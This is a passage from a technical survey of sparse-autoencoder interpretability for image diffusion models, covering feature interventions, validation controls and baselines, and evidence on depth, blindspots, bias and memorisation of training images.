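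Weakening an object's features sometimes moves the object instead of removing it. In one RIEBench example, the prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop, and the edit should remove the laptop. The program weakened the laptop's features inside its outline, and a laptop appeared elsewhere. Surkov and colleagues describe this as a common failure. A likely reason is that the prompt still conditions every position in the image on a laptop, while the intervention suppresses the laptop's features at only some of them.

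RIEBench's scores may not reflect this failure, because the edit prompt is "a lion in a suit sitting at a table" and a picture that also contains a laptop still fits that description quite well. Checking only the masked region would be even more misleading, since the laptop is gone from there. A deletion test should cover the whole picture. If the object has moved, weakening the feature at every position would show whether the feature was wrong or the mask was too small.

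An intervention can also be too strong. In their style-change example, Surkov and colleagues tried to turn a photograph of a clown into pixel art, but the edit changed so much that they concluded they should have used fewer features and probably a lower strength. Such a large change can still raise the CLIP score, so it helps to check the LPIPS distance and the pictures themselves.

Strong negative values are hard to interpret because subtracting more than a feature contributed adds its opposite. When Surkov and colleagues scaled one feature of up.0.1 down to β = −6, the picture became bluer, and at β = 6 it became more orange. If the feature stands for orange light, removing it should leave neutral light, so the blue comes from subtracting too much. Similarly, if a cat disappears at a large negative strength, the model may have relied on the "cat" feature, or the subtraction may have pushed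 the activation towards something else.

Trying several strengths helps tell these cases apart. Xu and colleagues do this in their masked interventions, keeping the other generation conditions fixed. For the sloth, we could start at β = −1, which removes only what the "tuxedo" feature contributed. If the tuxedo disappears at that strength, the model was relying on the feature. If it disappears only at −6, we know the vector can affect tuxedos, but the model may not have needed the feature to draw one.

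## Checking features against baselines, chance and human judgement

A gallery of well-named features can look convincing even if the method has found very little. The four SDXL Turbo autoencoders together have 20,480 features, so if only 1% had neat-looking examples by luck, there would be about 200 to choose from. The images that activate a feature most strongly also tend to look alike whatever the feature is, because they come from the far end of a single direction, and positions with similar activations often show similar things. Even the top nine images for a random direction could all show bow ties.

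Researchers have tested such explanations mainly on language models. Their figures may not hold for image generators, but the same controls make sense there.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds equally convincing features in one, finding such features is not evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers"). They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted autoencoders to the trained models and to copies with random weights. Some of these copies kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder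 and used the descriptions to judge which highlighted words really activated them.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the input had no consistent structure. In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained networks.

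Autoencoders may still find learned structure in trained networks. Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it, and random weights preserve much of that structure. A feature that is active only on the word "percent" is easy to describe correctly. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, whereas the trained networks' features became less tied to particular words in later layers, a difference the score didn't measure. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

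To run this control on an image generator, we could randomise the denoiser's weights while keeping their scale. The randomised denoiser can't make pictures, so we would feed it noisy versions of finished ones. It would still respond to brightness and colour, so we should expect some tidy features for red areas or dark corners. The comparison is therefore especially important if the trained denoiser's gallery shows mainly colours, textures and positions. This control can only test descriptions of features, because the randomised network produces noise and an intervention would have no picture to change.

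Another option is to keep the trained network and randomise parts of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, the dictionary vectors stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, the dictionary vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

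The table shows results for one layer of Gemma, using autoencoders with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at once. "Concept detection" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept, where chance is 50%. "Editing" measures whether moving feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about it.

| Results in Korznikov and colleagues | Fully trained | Dictionary near random start | Dictionary random | Encoder random |
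|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the features were about as accurate for the nearly random dictionary (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). With so many features, some will match a concept by chance, and the editing test uses training to select from all of them.

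In Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, trained autoencoders did better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing, so their conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. Training could also put a good deal of a real concept into each vector of the nearly random dictionary, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Editing was clearly worse when the dictionary was completely random.

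They also tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. TopK, the type used for SDXL Turbo, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active. The problem may be milder for SDXL Turbo because its dictionaries are four times as long as an activation, compared with 32 times in this test, and smaller ratios make recovery easier. But a rare concept could lack a feature even when the reconstruction looks good.

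The paper's only test on images is a comparison by eye of trained and random autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. For a generator, we can easily add a numerical check to any intervention by repeating it with random vectors of the same length and with the vectors of other features. A "tuxedo" feature fails this check if those vectors also produce a tuxedo.

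### A second training run

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so another run on the same data may produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

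By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of features in a small Pythia model and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each run appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but the closest feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A feature with a clear description may therefore not appear in a second run. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

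Two dictionaries can span the same space even if none of their features match. Suppose one run produces the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces (2, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2), each divided by 3. Both sets span three-dimensional space, but no vector in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so the two runs would share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

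Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Together, the features that rarely reappeared still spanned largely the same space in each run.

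Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable features were active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often than descriptions of stable features did (39% against 11%). Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling several runs and keeping the features that reappeared most. It explained nearly as much variance as the original.

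Overlap figures range from 30% to 75%, so the figure for a diffusion model is hard to guess. The SDXL Turbo autoencoders have small dictionaries and few active features, which should raise the overlap, but they use TopK, which should lower it. Measuring the overlap takes little compute because the second run can reuse the stored activations. If a "tuxedo" feature has no counterpart in a second run, its vector may still edit pictures well, but Paulo and Belrose would regard the feature as part of one useful way to divide up the activations, not as an entry in a definitive list of the model's features.

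### Simpler methods

An autoencoder can pass both of these controls and still be unnecessary. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models and detecting concepts in them, found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

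In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

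Defenders of autoencoders answer that the choice of features was partly to blame. A feature that responds to a concept may not be the one that produces it, a distinction that Xu and colleagues also draw from earlier work on language models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a "partial rebuttal" of *AxBench*. When they selected and labelled features using supervision, steering came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, the method behind Concept Sliders. When they used only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, the selected features were still surprisingly good at producing what their labels described.

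This reply shows that the dictionaries contained better features than the ones the original test used. It may not justify using the dictionaries, since anyone with the labelled examples needed to select a feature could instead train a probe or average the differences between examples. The better argument for autoencoders is that a probe can find only concepts someone has already thought of.

Simple baselines also do well on image generators. In RIEBench, plain steering was highly effective without a dictionary. Adding an average difference in activations worked about as well as the time-aware autoencoders described earlier. Shabalin and colleagues found that autoencoders did better than most single neurons, but single neurons are an easier baseline to beat. For a known concept with example pictures, the difference of averages is the baseline that other methods need to outperform.

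### Human annotations and paired images

Researchers can test features against the labels people have already given to many image collections by hand, without running a new user study. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors. Neither model generates images, but researchers could adapt the method to models that do.

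It first matches features to annotated concepts. Each feature counts as active or inactive on each picture, and the score for a match is

F₁ = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pictures on which the feature correctly indicates the concept, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. Several features can share a concept, so the method starts with the best feature, sets aside the pictures that feature covers, and then finds the feature that best matches the rest. It stops when adding another feature no longer improves the score.

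Suppose pictures 1 to 4 show hats. A feature for top hats is active on pictures 1 and 2, and its F₁ is 4/6, or 0.67. A feature for caps is active on pictures 3, 4 and 5 and scores 0.57 by itself. Together they cover all four hats with one false alarm and score 0.89. A third feature, active on pictures 1, 2 and 6, also scores 0.57 but would add only a false alarm, so the method leaves it out.

A feature may match a concept well only because the concept often appears with something else in the data. If most people with hats are outdoors, a feature for sky will match "hat" fairly well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They used the image editor FLUX.2 to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

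For each pair, they look at whether any of the features matched to a concept is active before and after the change. A switch from off to on counts as 1, a switch from on to off as −1, and no change as 0. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ_rem the average for the one it removes. If the "spotted" features switch on in six of ten pairs and off in one, Δ_add is 0.5. If the "plain" features switch off in four pairs and never switch on, Δ_rem is −0.4, and the score is 0.9 out of a possible 2. When the edit only removes an object, Δ_add is zero and the maximum is 1.

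They then ran the same metrics on an untrained autoencoder. The matching score dropped clearly, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. But there was hardly any change in a score for how similar a feature's strongest images are to one another. Surkov and colleagues' specificity score works in much the same way, so an untrained autoencoder would be a useful further baseline for it.

Larger dictionaries gave mixed results. An untrained dictionary also matches more concepts as it grows, because it offers more candidates, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score. With TopK autoencoders on the bird pictures, the corrected match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, TAPAScore declined for three of the four types of autoencoder once the dictionary was large enough. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their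 dictionaries had at most 4,096 features and described whole images. The best size for a dictionary that describes individual image positions in a denoiser could be quite different.

The method depends on the annotations. It can't assess a feature for diagonal composition if nobody has labelled diagonals, and an edit that also alters the lighting could make the wrong feature respond. On a diffusion model, we could add the same noise to both pictures of a pair, run the denoiser on each, and compare the features. Pairs generated from two similar prompts, as in RIEBench, are easier to make, but the two pictures often differ in more than what the changed word describes.

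### Circular scores

A CLIP score is not fully independent evidence about a model that receives its prompts through CLIP. Suppose CLIP's text encoder gives "tuxedo" and "dark suit" nearly the same vector. Stable Diffusion learns to draw from that vector, so it may produce a dark suit when prompted for a tuxedo. CLIP then scores the picture against the same vector, so the dark suit scores well.

The circularity is only partial, because the score also uses CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use for ordinary prompts, so a picture of a beach will still score badly for "tuxedo". The overlap is greatest when the generator and the score use the same version of CLIP, and smaller when the generator relies partly or wholly on other text encoders.

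Other experiments are more directly circular. Kwon and colleagues trained their edits to score well under CLIP, as *CASL* does in its second stage, so a CLIP score of the result partly measures whether the training worked. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 for both selection and scoring, which creates a similar problem. A measure from another network, such as LPIPS, can help. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, doubling the strength of an edit did not raise the SigLIP 2 score further but nearly doubled the LPIPS change outside the edited region.

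LPIPS doesn't measure whether a suit is a tuxedo, though. To check that, we need a classifier trained separately on labelled pictures or, better, people who don't know which method made each picture, as in Mazur and colleagues' test with the stop sign. Even a hundred human judgements would show whether the automatic score ranks the methods correctly.

### Asking people to predict activations

People can also test a feature without naming it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues developed such a test for image classifiers in 2021. Participants studied example images for a unit in the network, then saw two new images and chose the one that activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and participants did much better. Real photographs helped them more than images optimised to activate the unit. This is a reason to show the ordinary images that most activate a feature alongside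 the optimised ones that Szokalski and Modrzejewski produce.

The same test would work for features of a generator, including ones that are hard to put into words. The choice of pairs matters a lot, because people can succeed with only a vague idea of the feature if one picture shows a man in a tuxedo and the other an empty beach. Pairing the tuxedo with a dark raincoat is a much better test. With 20 pairs, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so if 15 is the passing score, about two out of 100 meaningless features would pass.

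| Control | What it helps rule out | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Features that reflect only the data or the architecture | Its features get equally good descriptions |
| Random dictionary or vector | Success that comes from having many features or making any large change | Random vectors score or edit about as well |
| Second training run | Features that depend on the random seed | The feature has no close counterpart |
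| Simpler method | Results that don't require an autoencoder | An average difference in activations works as well |
| Pictures that differ in one attribute | Features for something that merely accompanies the concept | The feature doesn't respond when only the concept changes |
| Independent judge | Errors shared by the generator, the selection and the score | The improvement disappears |
| Human prediction with similar pairs | Examples that only seem to have something in common | People do no better than guessing |

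## What the evidence supports saying about what a model has learned

People often say that an image generator knows what a scene looks like, has gaps, holds stereotypes, or makes collages of its training images. Researchers have tested a version of each claim. Most of the evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion and other older models, so the findings may not hold for current ones.

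### Knowing what a scene looks like

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents depth, even though it was trained only on flat pictures and captions. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617, discarding distorted ones and ones without depth, such as black-and-white comics. They used one existing vision model to outline the main object in each finished picture and another to estimate how near each part of the scene was. They then trained linear probes to predict the outlines and the depth estimates from the activations at each self-attention layer and step.

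The outline scores are Dice coefficients, meaning twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 positions and they share 85, the score is 0.85. At the last step, probes on the expanding half of the U-net averaged 0.85 for outlines, while the best score on a network with random weights was 0.30. The depth error was 0.47, against 0.95 at best for the random network. By step 5, the Dice score was already 0.84 and the depth error 0.53, which agrees with other evidence that layout forms early. At that step, probes on the image autoencoder had a Dice score of only 0.15 and a depth error of 0.96, so the denoiser was not just passing on a depth map that could already be read from the noisy latent.

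To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally. They adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the new pictures matched the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for an unchanged picture. When they shifted the depth map in the same way, the median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for an unchanged picture.

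This is good evidence, because a change that merely disrupted the picture would be unlikely to move the object to the chosen place. They also added a second object to the depth map and moved it further away. In one example the second object shrank in the picture, but they had also shrunk it in the map, so the example doesn't show that the model applied perspective by itself.

The evidence therefore supports saying that this model works out a rough arrangement of near and far early on and uses it to make the picture. Saying that it "knows what a scene looks like" would imply that it also knows things like where the light comes from or what the back of a chair looks like. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they name lighting as a subject for future work. *TIDE* later reported features for 3D structure in diffusion transformers, so the finding may not be limited to U-nets.

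### Gaps

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real pictures with generated ones. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and generated a new picture from every caption with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They say all four models were trained on LAION-5B. They then described all the pictures using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, trained on the outputs of the vision model DINOv2. Its features therefore describe finished pictures, not the generators' activations.

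If a feature's average strength is r in the real pictures and g in the generated ones, its score is

δ = 1 / (1 + e^(r − g))

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score, δ, is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 between the averages, so they can miss the suppression of a concept that was weak or rare in the real pictures. If a feature averages 1.5 in the real pictures and never appears in the generated ones, its score is 0.18, so it doesn't count as suppressed.

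The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Some gaps were specific to one model. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three drew. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated strongly (0.82), but Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated much less with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). Shared training data therefore can't explain all of the gaps.

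How common a concept is may explain some of the differences between the generated and real pictures. Concepts that were common in the real pictures tended to have smaller differences, and rare ones larger differences, especially when they were suppressed. But the researchers estimated how common a concept was from the same 10,000 pictures, where a rare concept may appear only a few times, so chance could account for part of the pattern. They did not test the explanation directly by retraining a model with more examples of a rare concept. They found that a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on human preferences produced pictures closer to the real ones, so later training can also change the differences.

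The captions are another possible cause. Many LAION captions are product descriptions that leave out much of what is in the picture. If a garden photograph contains a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, nothing in the caption prompts the model to draw one. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that poor captions explain some of the differences, although the white space was missing even when the caption called for it.

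The study supports the claim that certain things appear less often in these models' images than in real pictures with the same captions, but not the claim that a model has no concept of a bird feeder. To test that second claim, we would prompt for bird feeders directly and, if none appeared, look for a feature or direction that could produce one.

### Stereotypes

Evidence of a stereotype has to show that the model associates gender with something else, such as a job. Finding a feature for gender is not enough, because a model that can draw both men and women must somehow represent the difference.

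Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, measured this association in h-space. They recorded the bottleneck activation at the first step of a latent diffusion model adapted to generate images in a few steps. For each profession, they measured how far the activation moved when they removed the gendered words from descriptions of a man and of a woman. If removing "female" moves the activation further than removing "male" does, the model's default for that job is closer to a man. They then used CLIP to classify the people in pictures generated from the neutral descriptions. The table gives six of the ten professions.

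| Profession in Zeng and colleagues | Extra distance of the female version from the neutral one | Pictures classified as female |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% |

Across the ten professions, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.86. The distance is still a poor guide to some jobs, since doctors had a larger distance than chefs but were shown as women far more often. The percentages appear to be based on about 60 pictures per profession, so the figure for pilots probably represents one picture of a woman.

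The percentages alone show that the output is skewed. The distances show that the skew is already present at the bottleneck in the first step, but not that the bottleneck causes it, because Zeng and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the proportions shifted. The study covers only gender. It doesn't compare the model with the real workforce or the training data, so it can't show whether the model exaggerates an existing imbalance.

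Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did intervene. Their method, DiffLens, trains a TopK autoencoder on the bottleneck of the U-net and looks for the features that most affect a classifier's prediction of gender, age or race. The score for feature i is

S_i = (s_i − s_i′) × (average gradient of the prediction with respect to s_i)

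Here s_i is the feature's strength and s_i′ is its baseline value. The gradient is averaged over points on the path from the baseline strengths of all the features to their actual strengths. If a feature rises from 0 to 2 and the average gradient is 0.1, the feature contributes 0.2 to the change in the predicted probability. DiffLens adds up each feature's scores over 1,000 generated pictures, selects the top features, and scales them or adds a constant to them during generation.

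Shi and colleagues measure bias as the Euclidean distance between the groups' proportions in the generated pictures and an even split. If 90% of the people are men, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. They used two gender classes, three age groups and four racial categories (white, Black, Asian and Indian). The table gives the results for a model that generates only faces and for Stable Diffusion, where they averaged over four occupations.

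| Distance from an even split in Shi and colleagues | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model, original | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 |
| Face model, DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| Face model, best other method | 0.003 | 0.511 | 0.317 |
| Stable Diffusion, original | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Stable Diffusion, DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Stable Diffusion, best other method | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.175 |

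The gender figures for Stable Diffusion correspond to a split of about 90 to 10 before the intervention and about 53 to 47 after it. The results for race are much weaker, and other methods did better on both models. Shi and colleagues say that some racial features were hard to identify. These may not be concentrated in a few features at the bottleneck, or the classifier may have selected the wrong features.

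The method for choosing features affected balance more than the dictionary did. On the face model, choosing single neurons by the gradient score reduced the gender distance from 0.226 to 0.072, while choosing the most active autoencoder features increased it to 0.303. The dictionary mainly helped preserve the rest of the picture.

Shi and colleagues looked at edited faces and named some of the gender features "short hair", "mustache" and "head down". A feature for faces seen from the side was linked to both age and gender, apparently because the model often drew older men in that pose. An apparent stereotype in the output can therefore come from several ordinary features that tend to occur together. The model has no single "bias feature" that engineers could delete, and changing the strength of these ordinary features also changes hair and pose.

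A careful public statement would name the model and the prompt when reporting, for example, that a model drew a woman in about one of 60 pictures of pilots. Whether it should draw women in half of those pictures, or in the same proportion as among real pilots, depends on what people want from the model and can't be determined from its activations.

### A collage of its training images

In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and two other companies. In their complaint, they called the model a collage tool. Stability AI replied that the model doesn't store images, and that training adjusts parameters that together capture what things look like. Both descriptions leave open several questions, including whether the model can reproduce whole training pictures, whether it combines pieces of them, and whether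 it has learned concepts that it can use in new pictures.

It can certainly reproduce some pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite their different starting noise, the researchers suspected a memorised picture. They then compared the suspects with the training data. Pixel distances confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. (The paper says that inspection added 13, which would make 107.)

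That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, in a search that targeted the pictures most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues tried 10,000 of the most unusual pictures, they found no copies. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data, as well as three unusual ones that appeared only once. How much a model memorises therefore depends on the model and its training.

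Later searches of Stable Diffusion used other prompts and a broader idea of copying. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) looked for templates, in which part of a picture stays the same while the rest varies. Online shops produce many such pictures by placing different designs on the same photograph of a shirt or a rug. The table shows the paper's comparison with earlier searches, including those by Somepalli and colleagues and by Webster.

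| Search | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 350,000 captions of the most duplicated pictures | 500 | 109 |
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 captions chosen at random from a training subset | 1 | 170 |
| Webster | 30,000 captions chosen for signs of memorisation | 500 | 153 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 product phrases, each with several patterns | about 100 | 67 templates |

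We can't compare these rates directly, because the searches chose their prompts differently and counted different things. The rates also don't show how often ordinary use produces a copy. Yarkoni and colleagues found the original picture for only some of their templates and inferred the others from repetition. But their prompts were much more like what a user might type. One prompt, "blue Unisex T-Shirt", produced the face of a real person whom it didn't name.

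Removing duplicates from the training data helps reduce memorisation. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies are "much rarer" in newer models trained on deduplicated data, although it still studies copied templates in Stable Diffusion 2.0. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten pictures that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, so memorisation has not been limited to the first Stable Diffusion models.

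The same model can copy some training pictures and still generate original ones. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a small model copied duplicated pictures but generated new ones based on the rest of its data. In a similar experiment with planted duplicates in *From Modes to Memories* (2026), about a third of the 50,000 samples were copies. Yet the paper's measure of memorisation barely distinguished pictures that appeared once in training from pictures absent from training (AUROC 0.528).

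Storage also limits how many pictures a model can memorize. Carlini and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million pictures, which is fewer than six parameters per picture. The model can't contain a usable copy of every picture, but it has plenty of room for a few hundred. They note that technical and legal experts were actively discussing whether even those copies mean that the model "contains" its training data.

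### Combining patches

A collage could also consist of pieces too small to show up in a search for copies. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out when a model would produce such a picture. They started from a puzzle: a model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce training pictures. Its best estimate of the clean picture would be a weighted average of the training pictures x_i, with weights

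w_i ∝ exp(−‖z_t − α_t x_i‖² / 2σ_t²)

Suppose two training pictures are at squared distances of 2 and 4 from the noisy picture. When σ_t is 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the distances stay the same while σ_t falls to 0.5, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. In practice the noisy picture also moves towards the nearer training picture, so the process ends at a copy of it.

Convolutional networks can't compute these weights for the whole picture, because they apply the same small filters at every position. Each output pixel depends mainly on its surroundings, and the network processes a patch the same way wherever it occurs. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It uses the same formula but compares patches instead of whole pictures, so each position can follow a different training picture.

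Their simplest example uses two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The finished pictures mix black and white areas, and each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Very many different pictures satisfy this rule, though the model learns from only two.

The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise, after setting the patch size at each step to match the networks. On small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces, the formula explained about 90% or more of the variation in a typical picture. It also predicted trousers with three legs. Near the end of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there already are.

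These networks took no text prompts and, in the main tests, had no attention. When Kamb and Ganguli tried a U-net with self-attention, their formula explained 77% of the variation in a typical picture, compared with 48% for a formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli did not test Stable Diffusion, so we can't conclude that it works the same way.

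Researchers also disagree about why denoisers rely on nearby pixels. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites work by Lukoianov and colleagues that attributes this mainly to correlations in the training pictures rather than the network's design. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), combining this idea with Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the most accurate model of this kind so far. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats network design and training as complementary explanations, because the design limits what the network can compute and training selects one of the possibilities.

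For the small models, "collage" is a fairly good description if we add that the final patches are only a few pixels wide. Patches that small can't contain a recognisable composition, although larger ones guide the early steps. The formula needs the whole training set to make its predictions, while the trained network has only its weights. The match between them therefore shows that they produce similar pictures, but it doesn't show that the network stores the patches.

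### Reusable concepts and the problem of style

Other experiments suggest that larger models combine concepts as well as pieces of pictures. Zeng and colleagues grouped food captions by their h-space activations and averaged the activations in each group. With the prompt "a photo of food", adding the average for square dishes produced a square plate, adding the average for soup pots produced a pot, and adding both produced a square pot. This is one example with one seed, but it fits the earlier results in which the same attention heads affected the horns of different animals, and learned hair colours worked in combinations absent from the training prompts.

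A model that reuses a concept might still copy training images. For example, it could have a general direction for "square" and still reproduce a particular photograph of a rug when the prompt matches the photograph's caption.

A feature for an artist's style doesn't show whether the model copies that artist's paintings. If adding a "Van Gogh" feature gives a picture of a car park thick, swirling brushstrokes, the model has evidently learned something that many of his paintings share and can apply it to a subject he never painted. But the feature may be just as active when the model produces a near-copy of *The Starry Night*, and a model could also copy a painting without having any feature for its style. Testing for copying requires comparing generated pictures with the training pictures, preferably over many prompts and seeds. The feature can at most suggest which pictures to compare.

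A style feature doesn't settle the legal question either. In Columbia News' *An Interdisciplinary Project Investigates Art Images and AI* (2026), the art historian Noam Elcott notes that styles traditionally can't be copyrighted, and asks how a network's encoding of style might affect copyright. He also sees no reason to assume that networks "see" style the way people do. A feature named after an artist may respond to brushwork, a palette or a favourite subject, and the artist might not regard any of these as their style.

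## Showing a model's internals to non-specialists

Researchers, companies and artists have built websites, painting tools and installations that show people without technical training what happens inside an image generator. Some explain how a prompt becomes vectors and noise becomes a picture. Others show the model's concepts by letting people view or change individual features.

Displays of concepts need more caution than displays of the process. Anyone who can read the code can check an explanation of the process, because engineers designed it. The name on a feature is somebody's guess, since nobody designed the features, and it can be wrong even if the display works perfectly. Visitors have no easy way to notice a wrong name.

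The formats also differ in how much visitors can do. Some only let them watch, while others let them compare two pictures, adjust a setting or paint a concept onto a canvas. More control gives visitors more chances to test what they are told, but only within the limits the designer sets.

### Watching and comparing the process

*Diffusion Explainer* runs in a web browser and shows how Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into an image. The user picks one of 13 prompts, such as one for a cute bunny in the style of a Pixar character, and watches noise turn into the picture. The user can also go to any of the 50 denoising steps. Clicking the text part of the diagram shows how the prompt becomes tokens and then vectors, and clicking the image part shows how the network predicts noise and removes it. Lee and colleagues left out the U-net's architecture and the model's training to keep the tool accessible.

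A second view compares two prompts that differ in only a few words, such as the bunny prompt with and without "pixar character". The extra words make the bunny more cartoon-like and its colours more vibrant, but its pose stays the same. This suggests that both pictures start from the same noise, which a fair comparison requires.

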